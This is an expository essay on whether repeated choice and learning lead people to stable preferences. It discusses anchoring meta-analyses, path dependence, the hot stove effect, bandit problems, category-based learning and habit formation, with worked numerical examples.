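Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the nine-round experiment with sounds in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014). They found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. They also argued that a surprising first result deserves less confidence than its significance level suggests, and that successful replication can greatly increase that confidence. If only 100 of 1,000 surprising hypotheses are true, and experiments detect 80 per cent of true effects, researchers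 will get 80 correct positive results. At the 5 per cent significance level, they will also get 45 false positives from the other 900 hypotheses, so only 64 per cent of the positive results will be right. Of those that also pass a second, independent test, about 97 per cent will be right.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices. The average correlation between anchor and price was between 0.27 and 0.29, depending on the method. It was 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the good, such as a price someone else had paid, and 0.21 for explicitly random ones. In studies that gave every participant a real stake, it was 0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.28), but incentives had no clear effect once Li and colleagues allowed for other differences between the studies. These averages may be somewhat high because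 small studies with small effects seem to be missing from the literature, although a formal test for this was not significant.

A correlation of 0.21 means that a random number accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's prices. If bids for a keyboard average $20 with a standard deviation of $10, people with the highest fifth of numbers would bid about $23 and those with the lowest fifth about $17. That difference would matter to a shop, but it is far smaller than the original threefold gap.

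Anchoring seems stronger in other judgements than in valuation. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covering 2,601 effect sizes from many kinds of task, reports an average difference of 0.83 standard deviations between high and low anchors, which remains large after corrections for publication bias. The correlation of 0.21 for random anchors in valuation corresponds to roughly half of that 0.83. The reason may be that people have less idea of the temperature in Antarctica than of what they would pay for chocolates.

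Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that familiarity might explain why they found no anchoring effect with lotteries, but their lotteries were also simple. Someone who sees an even chance of $100 can work out that it pays $50 on average, and so has little need for another number. In Isoni and colleagues' auctions, arbitrary lists did shift the price of a lottery with a low chance of winning. None of these experiments followed people with different anchors through months of buying and using the same product, so they don't show whether long common experience would erase the remaining effect.

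### Searching near the first success

People can also end up with different preferences because their first experience affects what they try next. In *Path Dependent Preferences* (2006), Steve Hoeffler, Dan Ariely and Pat West found that people who had a good early experience tended to look for more of the same, and that the preferences they developed depended on where they had started.

This can happen even to someone whose tastes never change. For example, someone new to curry might have ten strengths to choose from. The table shows how much she would enjoy each one, but she can find out only by eating it.

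| Strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

She tries the strengths next to her current one and switches if she likes one better. If her first curry has a strength of 5 or less, she will settle on 3. If it is 6 or more, she will settle on 9, which she enjoys much more. In either case, she can correctly rank everything she has tried.

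Her case shows that someone can have an underlying preference, as Plott's hypothesis assumes, without experience leading her to it. Every meal gives her accurate information about her taste, but she can still spend years eating the wrong curry because she keeps ordering what she knows. More meals of her own choosing won't help, but one with a friend who orders a 9 would. We should therefore expect biased search to produce both consistent choices and path-dependence, and the path-dependence to fade if everyone has to sample the whole range. Ordinary shopping seldom forces people to do that, and short experiments cannot show how often people find a better option by chance.

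### Practice that does not carry over

People may learn from practice how to handle a particular kind of choice without learning what they want. *Choice Construction Versus Preference Construction* (2008), by On Amir and Jonathan Levav, draws this distinction. They found that people who chose repeatedly in one context became consistent within it but did not carry a stable preference into another.

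A choice between laptops can illustrate the difference. One laptop is light and another has a long battery life. The shop also displays a "decoy", which is slightly heavier than the light laptop and has a slightly worse battery. The decoy is plainly worse than the light laptop but not the long-lasting one, which gives a hesitant customer an easy reason to pick the light one. If he makes twenty such choices with different models, he may pick the lighter laptop every time. An observer would conclude that he cares more about weight than battery life. But if the shop then switches to decoys that are plainly worse than the long-lasting laptop but not the light one, he may pick the long-lasting laptop just as reliably.

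He has learned to look for the option that clearly beats another, which works equally well in both displays. He never had to decide how many hours of battery life he would give up for a lighter laptop. Practice with pairs of laptops and no decoy would have forced him to make that decision, and might have taught him something he could use elsewhere.

*Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) models how such a chooser might think. The chooser in the model infers what to pick from what was acceptable in the past, rather than looking up a value for each option, and gives more weight to occasions when similar options were available. These inferences amount to an ordinary preference ordering under some histories, but under others the chooser's preference between two options depends on what else is on offer.

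Practice of this kind makes people consistent only while the context stays the same. It need not make them path-dependent, because the laptop buyer follows the current display, whichever one he practised with. More practice in the same context would not help, since his choices there are already perfectly consistent. An experimenter therefore has to test people on menus that differ from the ones they practised on. Dohmen and Gerasimou's menus of two, three and four lotteries provide a partial check, because one ordering had to fit the choices from all of them.

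### The weight of the first result

When people choose repeatedly and see the results, the first result can influence them for longer than the information it provides would justify. Hanan Shteingart, Tal Neiman and Yonatan Loewenstein called this "outcome primacy" in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning* (2013). They analysed more than 200,000 choices from an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between two options and saw what they earned. The result of someone's first try had a substantial and lasting effect on their later choices. Chance determined that result, so differences in taste between lucky and unlucky beginners are unlikely to explain the effect.

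Their explanation is that the first result replaces whatever the person expected, while each later result only adjusts the estimate. Suppose a man closes a tenth of the gap between his estimate and each new result. His first result would normally start with a weight of 0.1, but if it replaces his estimate, it starts with a weight of 1. After twenty more tries, these weights fall to about 0.01 and 0.12, so the first result still matters ten times as much if it replaced his estimate.

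The influence of a first result fades with each further try, not with time. A person whose first result was bad may therefore avoid the option and keep his bad impression. This would also help to explain why people who learn from experience underweight rare events. An option with a 5 per cent chance of a large prize disappoints 19 out of 20 people on their first try, and some of them will hardly try it again.

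Outcome primacy can produce steady choices, since a person may stick with the option that first paid well. These choices are path-dependent for at least as long as the effect lasts. The experiment does not show that the effect would last if people had to keep trying both options. In the example above, another forty forced tries would reduce the weight of the first result from 0.12 to about 0.002.

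### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and then rate the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists often explained this as a way to avoid the discomfort of having given up something good. If they were right, a choice made on a whim could create a preference.

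Keith Chen and Jane Risen raised a statistical objection in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). A person's choice tells us something about what she already liked, which a noisy first rating may have missed. Imagine a woman who rates two kettles at 5 out of 10. She really likes one at 6 and the other at 4, and her second ratings are accurate on average. If she chooses the better kettle 80 per cent of the time, then on average the chosen kettle will be ahead in the second ratings by

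0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points.

Her liking for the kettles didn't change, but it looks as if her choice changed her preferences, because she had rated the kettles equally before she chose.

Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate the options twice before choosing. Their ratings of the option they later chose still tended to rise, even though they had not yet made the choice and so it could not have caused the rise. To measure the effect of choosing, researchers therefore have to compare people who choose after the first rating but before the second with people who choose after both.

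Another solution is to make the choice itself random. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan asked people to pick between two holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too briefly to read. No destinations had appeared, so the choices could not reflect people's tastes, yet they later gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had chosen. Their ratings did not change in this way when a computer made the choice. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, covered 43 studies that avoided Chen and Risen's problem and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

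The effect may not extend to choices with money at stake. *Does choice change preferences?* reports an experiment that paired lotteries at random with obviously better or worse ones. It found no sign that choosing a lottery made people more likely to choose it again. This might be because the choices were so easy that people had nothing to justify afterwards. Another possibility is that people change what they say about a holiday more readily than which lottery they choose.

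Where the effect does occur, whether it makes people consistent depends on what they come to like more. Suppose Tom starts by liking apples, oranges and pears equally, at 5 points each. Whenever he chooses one fruit over another, the chosen fruit gains a point and the rejected one loses a point. He tosses a coin and takes an apple over an orange, which leaves apples at 6 and oranges at 4. He now prefers pears to oranges, and choosing a pear over an orange brings pears level with apples at 6. Another toss decides between those two, and he ends up with an ordering that has oranges at the bottom. If the first coin had landed the other way, he would have ranked oranges above apples. He has become consistent in the same way as Ben. If he instead comes to favour "the apple when the alternative is an orange", each choice strengthens only his preference within that pair, and he could settle into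 a cycle just as firmly.

In a later study, Sharot and colleagues found that changes in people's ratings of holiday destinations were still detectable about three years after the choice. But most participants had probably not visited the places in between. Spending a week in each would give them much better reasons to prefer one, and the study does not show whether the old choice would still matter after that.

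## Trial and error and when the starting point stops mattering

We can use simple models of trial and error to work out how long a first impression lasts when someone keeps trying the options. Most of these models give each option a fixed average payoff. This favors Plott's hypothesis, because the models assume that an underlying preference exists and test only whether the learner finds it through experience.

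### How a first estimate fades

Most of these models use some version of the rule

new estimate = old estimate + a × (payoff − old estimate)

where a, the step, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a woman expects 10 units of enjoyment from a café that really gives her 6 on every visit, and her step is 0.1. Her first visit lowers her estimate from 10 to 9.6, so her error falls from 4 to 3.6. Each visit leaves 90 per cent of the error, and n visits leave (1 − a)ⁿ of it. After 50 visits about 0.5 per cent remains, and her estimate is 6.02. If she had started by expecting 2, it would be 5.98.

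Real cafés vary from day to day. If this one gives her 5 or 7 at random, her estimate never settles, because the latest visit always counts for a tenth of it. Even after many visits, it will typically be off by about 0.23. She can remove this noise by averaging all her visits, which means using smaller and smaller steps. The learner in *Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2026) averages this way, and the starting estimate counts as some number of earlier observations.

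If the steps shrink too fast, though, the starting point never stops mattering. Suppose the step sizes are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The share of the starting error that remains is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which never falls below one half.

| Rule | Starting error left after 50 tries | After 500 tries | Does the estimate settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step of 0.1 | 0.5% | Almost none | No |
| Averaging, with the start counted as five tries | 9% | 1% | Yes, on the true average |
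| Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 51% | 50% | Yes, but halfway between the start and the truth |

For a learner to reach the true average from any starting point, its step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The first condition ensures that experience eventually outweighs the starting point, and the second ensures that the noise dies away.

Averaging also requires stable payoffs. If the café changes its chef after her hundredth visit, her estimate will take another hundred visits to move halfway to the new quality. With a fixed step of 0.1, it would take seven.

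Someone who gives each option a number and picks the highest will never choose in a cycle as long as the numbers don't change. This kind of learner is consistent from the start, and experience only makes her more accurate. She may contradict an earlier choice when her estimates change, but this stops once they settle. Jehiel and Satpathy note that if she keeps a separate average for every option and never completely stops trying any of them, her averages approach the true ones. Learning then removes both the influence of her starting point and her inconsistent choices, as Plott wanted.

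*A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* departs from this rule. Its learner adds a fixed starting bias to the average of recent payoffs, whereas the woman in the café gradually replaces her starting estimate. The bias therefore stays at full strength however long the learner keeps choosing and however far back it remembers. If a man has a bias of 2 towards apples, which give him 5, and none towards pears, which give him 6, he will keep favouring apples.

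*A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* also proves that a learner who remembers only the last payoff can have intransitive preferences. The man from the section on gambles, who picks whichever of two options has just paid more, is an example. Suppose option A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. All three pay 5 on average. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, as does B against C, and C against A. He will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A more often than not, however many rounds he plays.

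### Quitting too soon

A learner who averages past results learns an option's true average value only if he keeps trying it. Suppose an unfamiliar option yields 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, while a familiar one always yields 0. The unfamiliar option is better because it yields 0.2 on average. The learner keeps trying it while his running average is zero or more, and quits for good once the average turns negative.

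His average turns negative as soon as his losses outnumber his wins. Let q be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 he loses on the first try and quits at once. With probability 0.6 he wins and is one ahead. To quit from there, he has to fall back to level and then fall one behind, and each of these has probability q. So

q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ⅔. Wins outnumber losses in the long run, so some learners never fall behind, which rules out 1. Two thirds of learners therefore abandon the better option. Most of them do so quickly, with 40 per cent of all learners quitting after one try and 54 per cent within five. The two-thirds figure is the chance of losing divided by the chance of winning, 0.4/0.6, and the same formula holds for any option that wins more than half the time.

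Everyone ends up choosing consistently. The quitters always choose the familiar option, and the others always choose the unfamiliar one. They all have the same tastes and faced the same options, so their choices differ only because of luck. Like Ben, they would pass any test for cyclic choices.

Two thirds of them give up a good option, but none would stick with a bad one forever. If the unfamiliar option won only 40 per cent of the time, everyone who tried it would eventually fall behind and quit.

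The man is less likely to give up the good option if he is more patient. If he quits only when he is five losses behind, he gives it up with probability (⅔)⁵, or 13 per cent. But when the option is bad, he loses 5 before he quits instead of 1. Forcing people to keep trying also helps, as the forced trades did in Engelmann and Hollard's experiment. If everyone had to make twenty tries before they could quit, 29 per cent would eventually give up the good option.

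A fixed step makes matters worse, because it gradually erases a good record as well as a bad start. The man's estimate can never exceed 1, and with a step of 0.1, seven losses in a row will bring even an estimate of 1 below zero. The chance that the next seven tries are all losses is only 0.4⁷, or about 1 in 600, but such a run is certain to come eventually, after about a thousand tries on average. Every learner who uses this rule therefore ends up quitting.

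### When giving up is the best policy

The man might seem simply too hasty. Economists have studied how a perfectly rational learner would handle the same problem, which they call a bandit problem after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to decide whether to play the one that has paid best so far or try the others to learn more about them.

In 1974 Michael Rothschild applied this to a seller who does not know how many people will buy at each price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* that he asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to eventually learn the true demand. When the seller chooses from a finite list of prices, the answer is in general no.

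The earlier example shows why. Suppose the man knows that the unfamiliar option is either good, winning 60 per cent of the time, or bad, winning 40 per cent, and at first thinks the two equally likely. He plans perfectly, but values a payoff in each round 10 per cent less than the same payoff one round earlier. Let π be the probability he gives to the option being good. One more try pays

0.2π − 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2(2π − 1)

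on average. At best, that try would tell him the whole truth. If the option turned out to be good, he would gain 0.2 in every later round, which is worth 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1.8 to him now. So another try is worth at most 0.2(2π − 1) + 1.8π, which is negative when π is below 1/11.

Each loss multiplies the odds that the option is good by 0.4/0.6, or ⅔. Once he has had six more losses than wins, π is about 8 per cent, so he should certainly have stopped by then. After stopping he learns nothing more, so he never has a reason to start again. The probability that a good option will at some point fall six losses behind is (⅔)⁶, or about 9 per cent, so at least that share of perfect planners give up the better option for ever.

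The true share is much higher, because a single try never fully reveals whether the option is good and so is worth less than this limit. The exact solution is to stop as soon as he has had two more losses than wins. A good option falls that far behind with probability (⅔)², or 44 per cent. That is still less than the two thirds who give up a good option when they quit one loss behind, but the planners who give one up under the exact solution have made no mistake. Even if the man knew in advance that his policy had this flaw, he would keep it, because he would expect to lose more from further tries than he would gain. A defender of Plott's hypothesis therefore cannot assume that sufficiently rational people will learn all their preferences.

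A seller can also stop learning while she continues to sell. Harrison and colleagues describe a seller who knows that demand follows one of two lines. At a price of p dollars, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p on the first line and 0.8 − 0.3p on the second. The lines cross at $1, where both probabilities are one half, so a seller who charges $1 learns nothing from any sale or refusal. If she gives the second line a probability of two thirds, she expects a customer to buy with probability 1 − 0.5p, and a price of $1 maximises her expected revenue from the next customer. She therefore keeps charging $1, and her beliefs never change. Her best price would be about 78 cents if the first line is true and $1.33 if the second is, so she earns between 6 and 8 per cent less than she could expect to earn at the best price.

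This seller looks only one customer ahead, but Andrew McLennan had shown in 1984 that a seller who plans for the whole future can also get stuck at such a price if she discounts later profits. Harrison and colleagues also found that slightly changing the short-sighted policy, so that the seller avoids prices from which she learns little, limits her losses. Her total expected loss, compared with someone who knew demand from the start, then stays below a fixed limit however many customers come.

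### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on one again, even a cold one. Psychologists and organisation theorists call the resulting bias the hot stove effect. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that any process that repeats what has succeeded becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias mainly affects risky options and new ones.

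Suppose the unfamiliar option is equally likely to win or lose and pays 0 on average, the same as the familiar one. A learner who quits once he falls behind will eventually quit. Everyone in a large group would end up choosing the safe option, even though none of them dislikes risk and all would be indifferent if they knew the odds. Their steady choices result from how they learned rather than from discovering an attitude to risk, though an economist would probably call them risk-averse.

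Denrell and March found that people take more risks and try more new things when they adapt slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory for what happened. Such people are slower to act on a disappointment, so they are less likely to give up a good option too soon. But like the man who waits until he is five losses behind, they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

The bias arises even if people never quit an option but only choose it less often when they think poorly of it, as Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to seem one point too good or one point too bad on a first visit. People who liked it go nine more times, and people who didn't go once more. If their later visits are accurate on average, the first group's error shrinks to a tenth of a point, but the second group's shrinks only to half a point. Averaged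 over everyone, the restaurant seems 0.2 points worse than it is.

Someone who sees how the rejected option would have turned out avoids this problem. An investor who sells a share can still look up its price every day, which corrects her low opinion of it, but a diner who stops going to a restaurant can only learn that it's better than he thought from friends who still go.

### An experiment with imaginary fruit

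Researchers can't easily measure how often people miss out on things they would like, because nobody knows how much they would have liked them. The working paper *Preference Discovery* avoids this problem by assigning people their tastes. In the 2019 version, 646 people played an online game in which they bought bread and ten fictional fruits. The experimenters randomly set the value of each fruit for each person, and paid people according to the total value of what they bought. So each person had a true preference ordering that the experimenters knew.

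Bread was always available and always worth 65 points. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points and appeared in either a quarter or half of the rounds. At first, people saw only a guess of each fruit's value, which was the true value plus a random error of up to 25 points for some people and up to 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit permanently replaced the guess with the true value. People could buy three or six units in every round, and played either 10 or 20 rounds.

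| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried every fruit by the end | 16% | 50% |
| Had tried every fruit that was better than bread | 26% | 58% |
| Value obtained in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 91% | 95% |
| Average error in what people believed the goods were worth | −2.9 points | −2.0 points |

By the end of 20 rounds, people had learned about 87 per cent of the values on average. Their errors had averaged nearly zero at the start, but those that remained were mostly underestimates. People bought the fruits they had overvalued and so corrected those errors, but they tended to avoid the ones they had undervalued. By round 20, the fruits they had never tried were worth 15 points more on average than they believed. This is like the hot stove effect, except that a low guess was enough to keep people away, without any bad experience.

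The guesses contained a random error, so the experiment also gives direct evidence of path-dependence. Among people with the smaller errors, a 10-point higher guess for a fruit made them about 7 percentage points more likely to have learned its value, averaged over the game. Two people with the same tastes could therefore finish with different rankings because they had seen different random numbers at the start.

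As the game went on, people contradicted their earlier choices less often, at least after the first five rounds. Three quarters of those who played 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last five. Many had stopped looking for better options, though an observer who saw only their choices might conclude that they had discovered their preferences.

It is less clear how much of this would last. People knew when the game would end, and trying new fruit makes little sense when there are few rounds left to enjoy it. The paper therefore reports how many people had tried everything that was worth trying from their own point of view, yet had still missed a fruit better than bread. If a fruit is worth trying only when a person guesses that it is better than bread, 33 per cent of those with 20 rounds were in this position. If people should also put a generous value on what they might learn, the figure falls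 to 12 per cent. People's behaviour was closer to the first standard.

In about a fifth of all choices, people picked a good that they knew was worth less than another on offer, though usually only slightly less. But in the final round, people whose choices matched their beliefs did no better than people whose choices did not, so these mistakes seem to explain little of the final shortfall.

The 2017 version, which is purely theoretical, proves that a person with an unlimited life will eventually learn how much she likes any food she starts out willing to eat, but will never find out about one she wrongly believes to be unpleasant. So as she becomes more experienced, a new food that someone talks her into trying is increasingly likely to be a pleasant surprise. The proof assumes that she treats her guesses as certain and learns nothing about other foods from tasting one. Real eaters are more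 curious than this, and someone who has come to like celeriac may well try parsnips.

### Choices that feed on their own success

A person may choose an option more often just because it has gone well before, without estimating its value. The Polya urn from the first section models such a person. Suppose a man picks apples or pears with probabilities proportional to the number of balls for each fruit in the urn. He enjoys both equally, and adds a ball for whichever he has just eaten.

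After two fruits, he has eaten two apples with probability ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, two pears with the same probability, and one of each with the remaining third. Likewise, after a hundred fruits, every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely. His share of apples gradually settles, because each new ball makes up a smaller part of the urn. It is as likely to settle near 12 per cent as near 83 per cent or any other share. Someone who saw only his later choices would see a stable habit and might mistake it for a preference he had from the start.

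This habit does him no harm, because he likes both fruits equally. If he enjoys apples twice as much and adds two balls for each apple and one for each pear, early luck affects only how long he takes to settle on apples. In proportion to their number, apple balls now multiply twice as fast as pear balls, so the number of pear balls grows only like the square root of the number of apple balls. When there are 10,000 apple balls, there will be about 100 pear balls, and the share of pears keeps falling towards zero. Alan Beggs proved in 2005 that a rule of this kind, which Ido Erev and Alvin Roth had proposed for games, eliminates options that are always worse.

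Other rules reinforce success too strongly. Suppose a man starts by choosing apples with probability ½. Every pear he eats halves the probability that he chooses an apple next time, and every apple, being better, cuts the probability of a pear by three quarters. The probability that he never eats an apple at all is

½ × ¾ × ⅞ × … ≈ 0.29.

With the urn, the probability of starting with an unbroken run of n pears is

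½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

which shrinks to nothing as n grows. Under both rules the man becomes less and less likely to try an apple. With the urn, this happens slowly enough that he is bound to try one eventually. With the halving rule, it happens so fast that he may never do so.

Since he could also settle on pears after eating a few apples, the total probability that he ends up with the worse fruit is more than 29 per cent. If each pear cuts the probability of an apple by only a tenth, the probability that he eats nothing but pears falls to about 0.3 per cent. But Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?*, proved that a learner using a rule of this type can still end up with the worse option if the step is constant, however small, or if it shrinks too slowly.

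This is consistent with the earlier warning about steps that shrink too fast, because the two rules update different things. In the café, the step changed the woman's estimate, and she kept visiting regardless of it. Here the step changes the probability of choosing an option, so a large step can end the learning.

Like liking that grows from choosing, success-driven habits can form a cycle if success strengthens only the man's habit of choosing apples over oranges, and not his habit of choosing apples in general. Suppose he likes all three fruits equally and, in each pair, is equally likely to settle on either fruit. He will then end up with a cycle like Tom's one time in four. Further success would not correct it, because each of his choices keeps going well.

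### When options are lumped into categories

People rate kinds of wine rather than individual bottles, and this alone can undo the good results of averaging. Jehiel and Satpathy describe a woman new to Paris who rates wines by region, averaging her experiences of each. A third of restaurants offer only Bordeaux, a third only Chianti, and a third both. When both are available, she usually orders the region she rates higher but occasionally tries the other.

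Where both are on offer, the Bordeaux gives her 2 units of enjoyment and the Chianti 1. Where there is only one, it gives her z units, whichever it is. Let q be the share of visits to restaurants with both wines in which she orders the Bordeaux. Her averages will then approach

Bordeaux: (z + 2q)/(1 + q)

Chianti: (z + 1 − q)/(2 − q)

Her choices thus affect the quality of the wine in each average. Suppose restaurants that offer only one wine serve poor wine (z = 0). If she always picks Bordeaux when she can, her averages are 1 for Bordeaux and 0 for Chianti. If she always picks Chianti, they are 0 and ½. In both cases the wine she picks has the higher average, so she keeps picking it. Her first few bottles may decide which wine that is, even though Bordeaux is better wherever she has a choice.

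Now suppose that restaurants with only one wine choose it with care, and z = 11/3. The more often she picks Bordeaux over Chianti, the more mediocre Bordeaux she drinks, and the lower its average falls. Both averages approach 3 wherever she starts, and she orders Bordeaux about two thirds of the time when she could have either. But she ends up indifferent between a wine that gives her 2 and one that gives her 1.

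With three categories, her ranking may never settle. Suppose a third of restaurants offer A and B, a third offer B and C, and a third only C. The B wines are good in restaurants that also have A, and bad in those that have C. The C wines are good beside B but poor on their own. She then goes round as follows:

1. She starts to prefer A to B, so she drinks fewer of the good B wines. Her rating of B falls, and she also begins to choose C over B.
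2. Now she drinks fewer of the bad B wines. The few B wines she still tries are better on average, so her rating of B recovers.
3. She goes back to B. This leaves her drinking C mostly where it is the only wine, and her rating of C falls, which pushes her further towards B.
4. She is now drinking many of the bad B wines again. Her rating of B drops, A overtakes it, and she is back where she began.

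Jehiel and Satpathy prove that if she is sufficiently inclined to order the wine she rates highest, this cycle is almost certain to go on forever. Small changes in the quality of the wines or the mix of restaurants don't alter the result. The cycle continues even though she averages all her experience correctly. As her record grows, each new bottle changes her averages less, so each round of the cycle takes several times as many bottles as the one before. Someone who watched her for a month would think her tastes were settled. She would also grow more sure of them, because she assumes each category has one fixed average.

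At any moment she has an ordering of the three categories, but no single ordering fits her choices over a long period. Her ordering never settles, so more experience of the same kind can never make her choices consistent.

Even accurate ratings can lead a learner to the wrong choices. Suppose half of all menus offer A, which pays 0.6, and C, which pays 1. The other half offer B, which pays 0.4, and C, which now pays 0. She would do best by choosing C over A and B over C, as the ranking B, C, A implies, for an average of 0.7. But A always gives her 0.6 and B always gives her 0.4, so any sensible learner will rate A above B. With the averaging rule, she ends up choosing A from the first menu and B from the second, for an average of 0.5. Her final ranking is consistent and does not depend on where she started, but she would earn more with the ranking B, C, A.

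Someone else can exploit this kind of learning without saying anything false, by choosing which experiences the learner gets. Jehiel and Satpathy consider an online shop whose own brand covers a good product worth 4 to the customer and a bad one worth 0. A rival's product is always worth 3. If the shop hides the rival whenever the good product is on sale, the customer buys the good product and thinks better of the whole brand. She then buys the bad product a third of the time, even when she can see the rival, which is just often enough to bring the brand's average down to the rival's 3.

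These results come from a model, and people may not sort their experience so rigidly. A diner who notices that Bordeaux is better in some restaurants can make a new category. The problem also disappears if every menu includes every category, or if all the wines in a category are equally good on average. But a defender of Plott's hypothesis would have to show that one of these is true, not just that people have a lot of experience.

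### When beliefs come together

Many of these learners ended up in different places because they stopped seeing the same evidence. Suppose instead that two people start with different beliefs but agree on which events have zero probability. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if both see the same evidence and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, each should be certain that their predictions about everything still to come will grow closer and closer.

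Suppose two women watch the same gamble. One starts out thinking that every chance of winning from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The other starts as if she had also seen it win eight times in a row, so she expects it to win 90 per cent of the time. After 12 wins in 20 tries, the first woman puts the chance of another win at 59 per cent and the second puts it at 70 per cent. After 600 wins in 1,000 tries, their estimates are 60.0 and 60.3 per cent.

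A man who is certain that the gamble wins exactly nine times in ten will put all those losses down to bad luck and never come to agree with the two women. The theorem does not apply to him because he gives zero probability to a long-run frequency below 80 per cent, which both women thought possible.

The theorem also covers only what the observers will actually see. Suppose two analysts watch a shop that has one of the two demand lines described earlier and always charges $1. They can disagree completely about which line is true and still make identical predictions, because half of all customers buy at $1 on either line. They will never learn from watching the shop whether 32 or 44 per cent of customers would buy at $1.20.

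People who learn by trial and error often see different evidence, because each person's choices determine what that person sees. Two people may start with identical beliefs, but one quits after a single loss while the other plays a thousand rounds. They could come to agree if the one who quit watched the other play. Markets and gossip probably help people learn from each other in this way, at least about things like prices and the reliability of cars.

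But even complete agreement about the facts does not change people's tastes. The two women can agree that a gamble wins 60 per cent of the time, and one may stake £100 on it while the other refuses to stake anything. Neither has a false belief that more evidence could correct. They also can't pool what they learn about their own tastes, because one woman's enjoyment of celeriac is poor evidence about whether the other will like it. Each has to find out by eating it, and the theorem does not help if a taste for celeriac grows with every helping.

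## When consumption changes the tastes themselves

Suppose a woman avoids celeriac at first, eats it more and more often, and after twenty helpings chooses it over carrots. She may have liked it all along and needed time to find out, or she may have acquired the taste by eating it. Her choices would look the same either way. Plott's hypothesis requires that she liked it all along. Economists who study habit formation instead let a person's enjoyment of a good depend on how much of it they have been consuming. Experience can then lead to settled, consistent choices by changing tastes rather than revealing existing ones.

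### Learning a taste and acquiring one

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) models one person whose taste evolves and another who gradually learns about a fixed taste. An observer who sees choices from only one period cannot tell them apart and has to look at sequences of choices. Neither person can influence how her taste develops, so the paper does not cover tastes that grow with consumption.

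Sequences of choices can also make it look as if consumption changes tastes when tastes are fixed. Suppose half the people in an office lean towards tea and choose it over coffee 80 per cent of the time, while the other half choose tea 20 per cent of the time. Of those who chose tea yesterday, 80 per cent lean towards tea, so the share who choose it again today is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. Of those who chose coffee yesterday, only 32 per cent choose tea today. Yesterday's drink predicts today's only because people who already leaned towards tea were more likely to choose it on both days.

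Suppose the office kitchen stocks only tea on some randomly chosen floors one day and only coffee on the others. The next day, every floor has both. If the first day's drink has no effect on people, about half of them will choose tea on every floor. If more people choose tea on the floors that had only tea, drinking it must have affected their choice.

Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, makes the same distinction in a general model. In the usual models, past choices reveal tastes that change independently of those choices. Pramanik lets past choices also alter later tastes, and proves that some of the resulting patterns of choice do not fit any of the usual models. This suggests that choice data can sometimes show that tastes respond to choices. But in this model past choices alter tastes through what those choices suggest about the distribution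 of preferences, as when investors react to the mood of a market, rather than through one person's private habit.

The office experiment also leaves open whether people on the tea floors acquired a taste for tea or learned that they like it. Pramanik describes a condition that helps distinguish the two. Someone who is learning about a fixed taste, and who updates her beliefs correctly, cannot expect her estimate to move in a particular direction. If she expected to like celeriac more next month, she should already have raised her estimate.

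Suppose a hundred people each expect celeriac to give them 5 units of enjoyment. If eating it only teaches them how much they already like it, perhaps half discover that it gives them 8 and half that it gives them 2, so the average stays at 5. If eating it makes them like it more, the average might rise to 7. One person's change from 5 to 8 is consistent with both explanations, but the group's average can distinguish them.

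This test works only if everyone keeps eating, since people who give up after a bad first helping would drop out of the average, and if their initial expectations are right on average. If people start out too pessimistic about unfamiliar vegetables, learning alone will raise the average. An experimenter could avoid this problem by assigning some people three helpings and others thirty. Three helpings should be enough to find out what celeriac tastes like, so if those who had thirty like it much more on average, they have probably acquired the taste.

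### Habits that settle down

Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, modelled people whose tastes depend on what they consumed in the previous period. Each month, a person buys the basket of goods she likes best at current prices, given the tastes that last month's basket left her with. In symbols,

xₜ = h(p, m, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is this month's basket, p is the list of prices and m is the amount she spends. Long-run demand is a basket that reproduces itself, so that x = h(p, m, x). Once she is used to this basket, she wants to buy it again.

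Two simple rules show how much the form of a habit can matter. Suppose a woman spends a share s of her budget on coffee this month and the rest on tea. Under a linear rule, her coffee share next month is 0.2 + 0.5s, and under an S-shaped rule, it is 3s² − 2s³.

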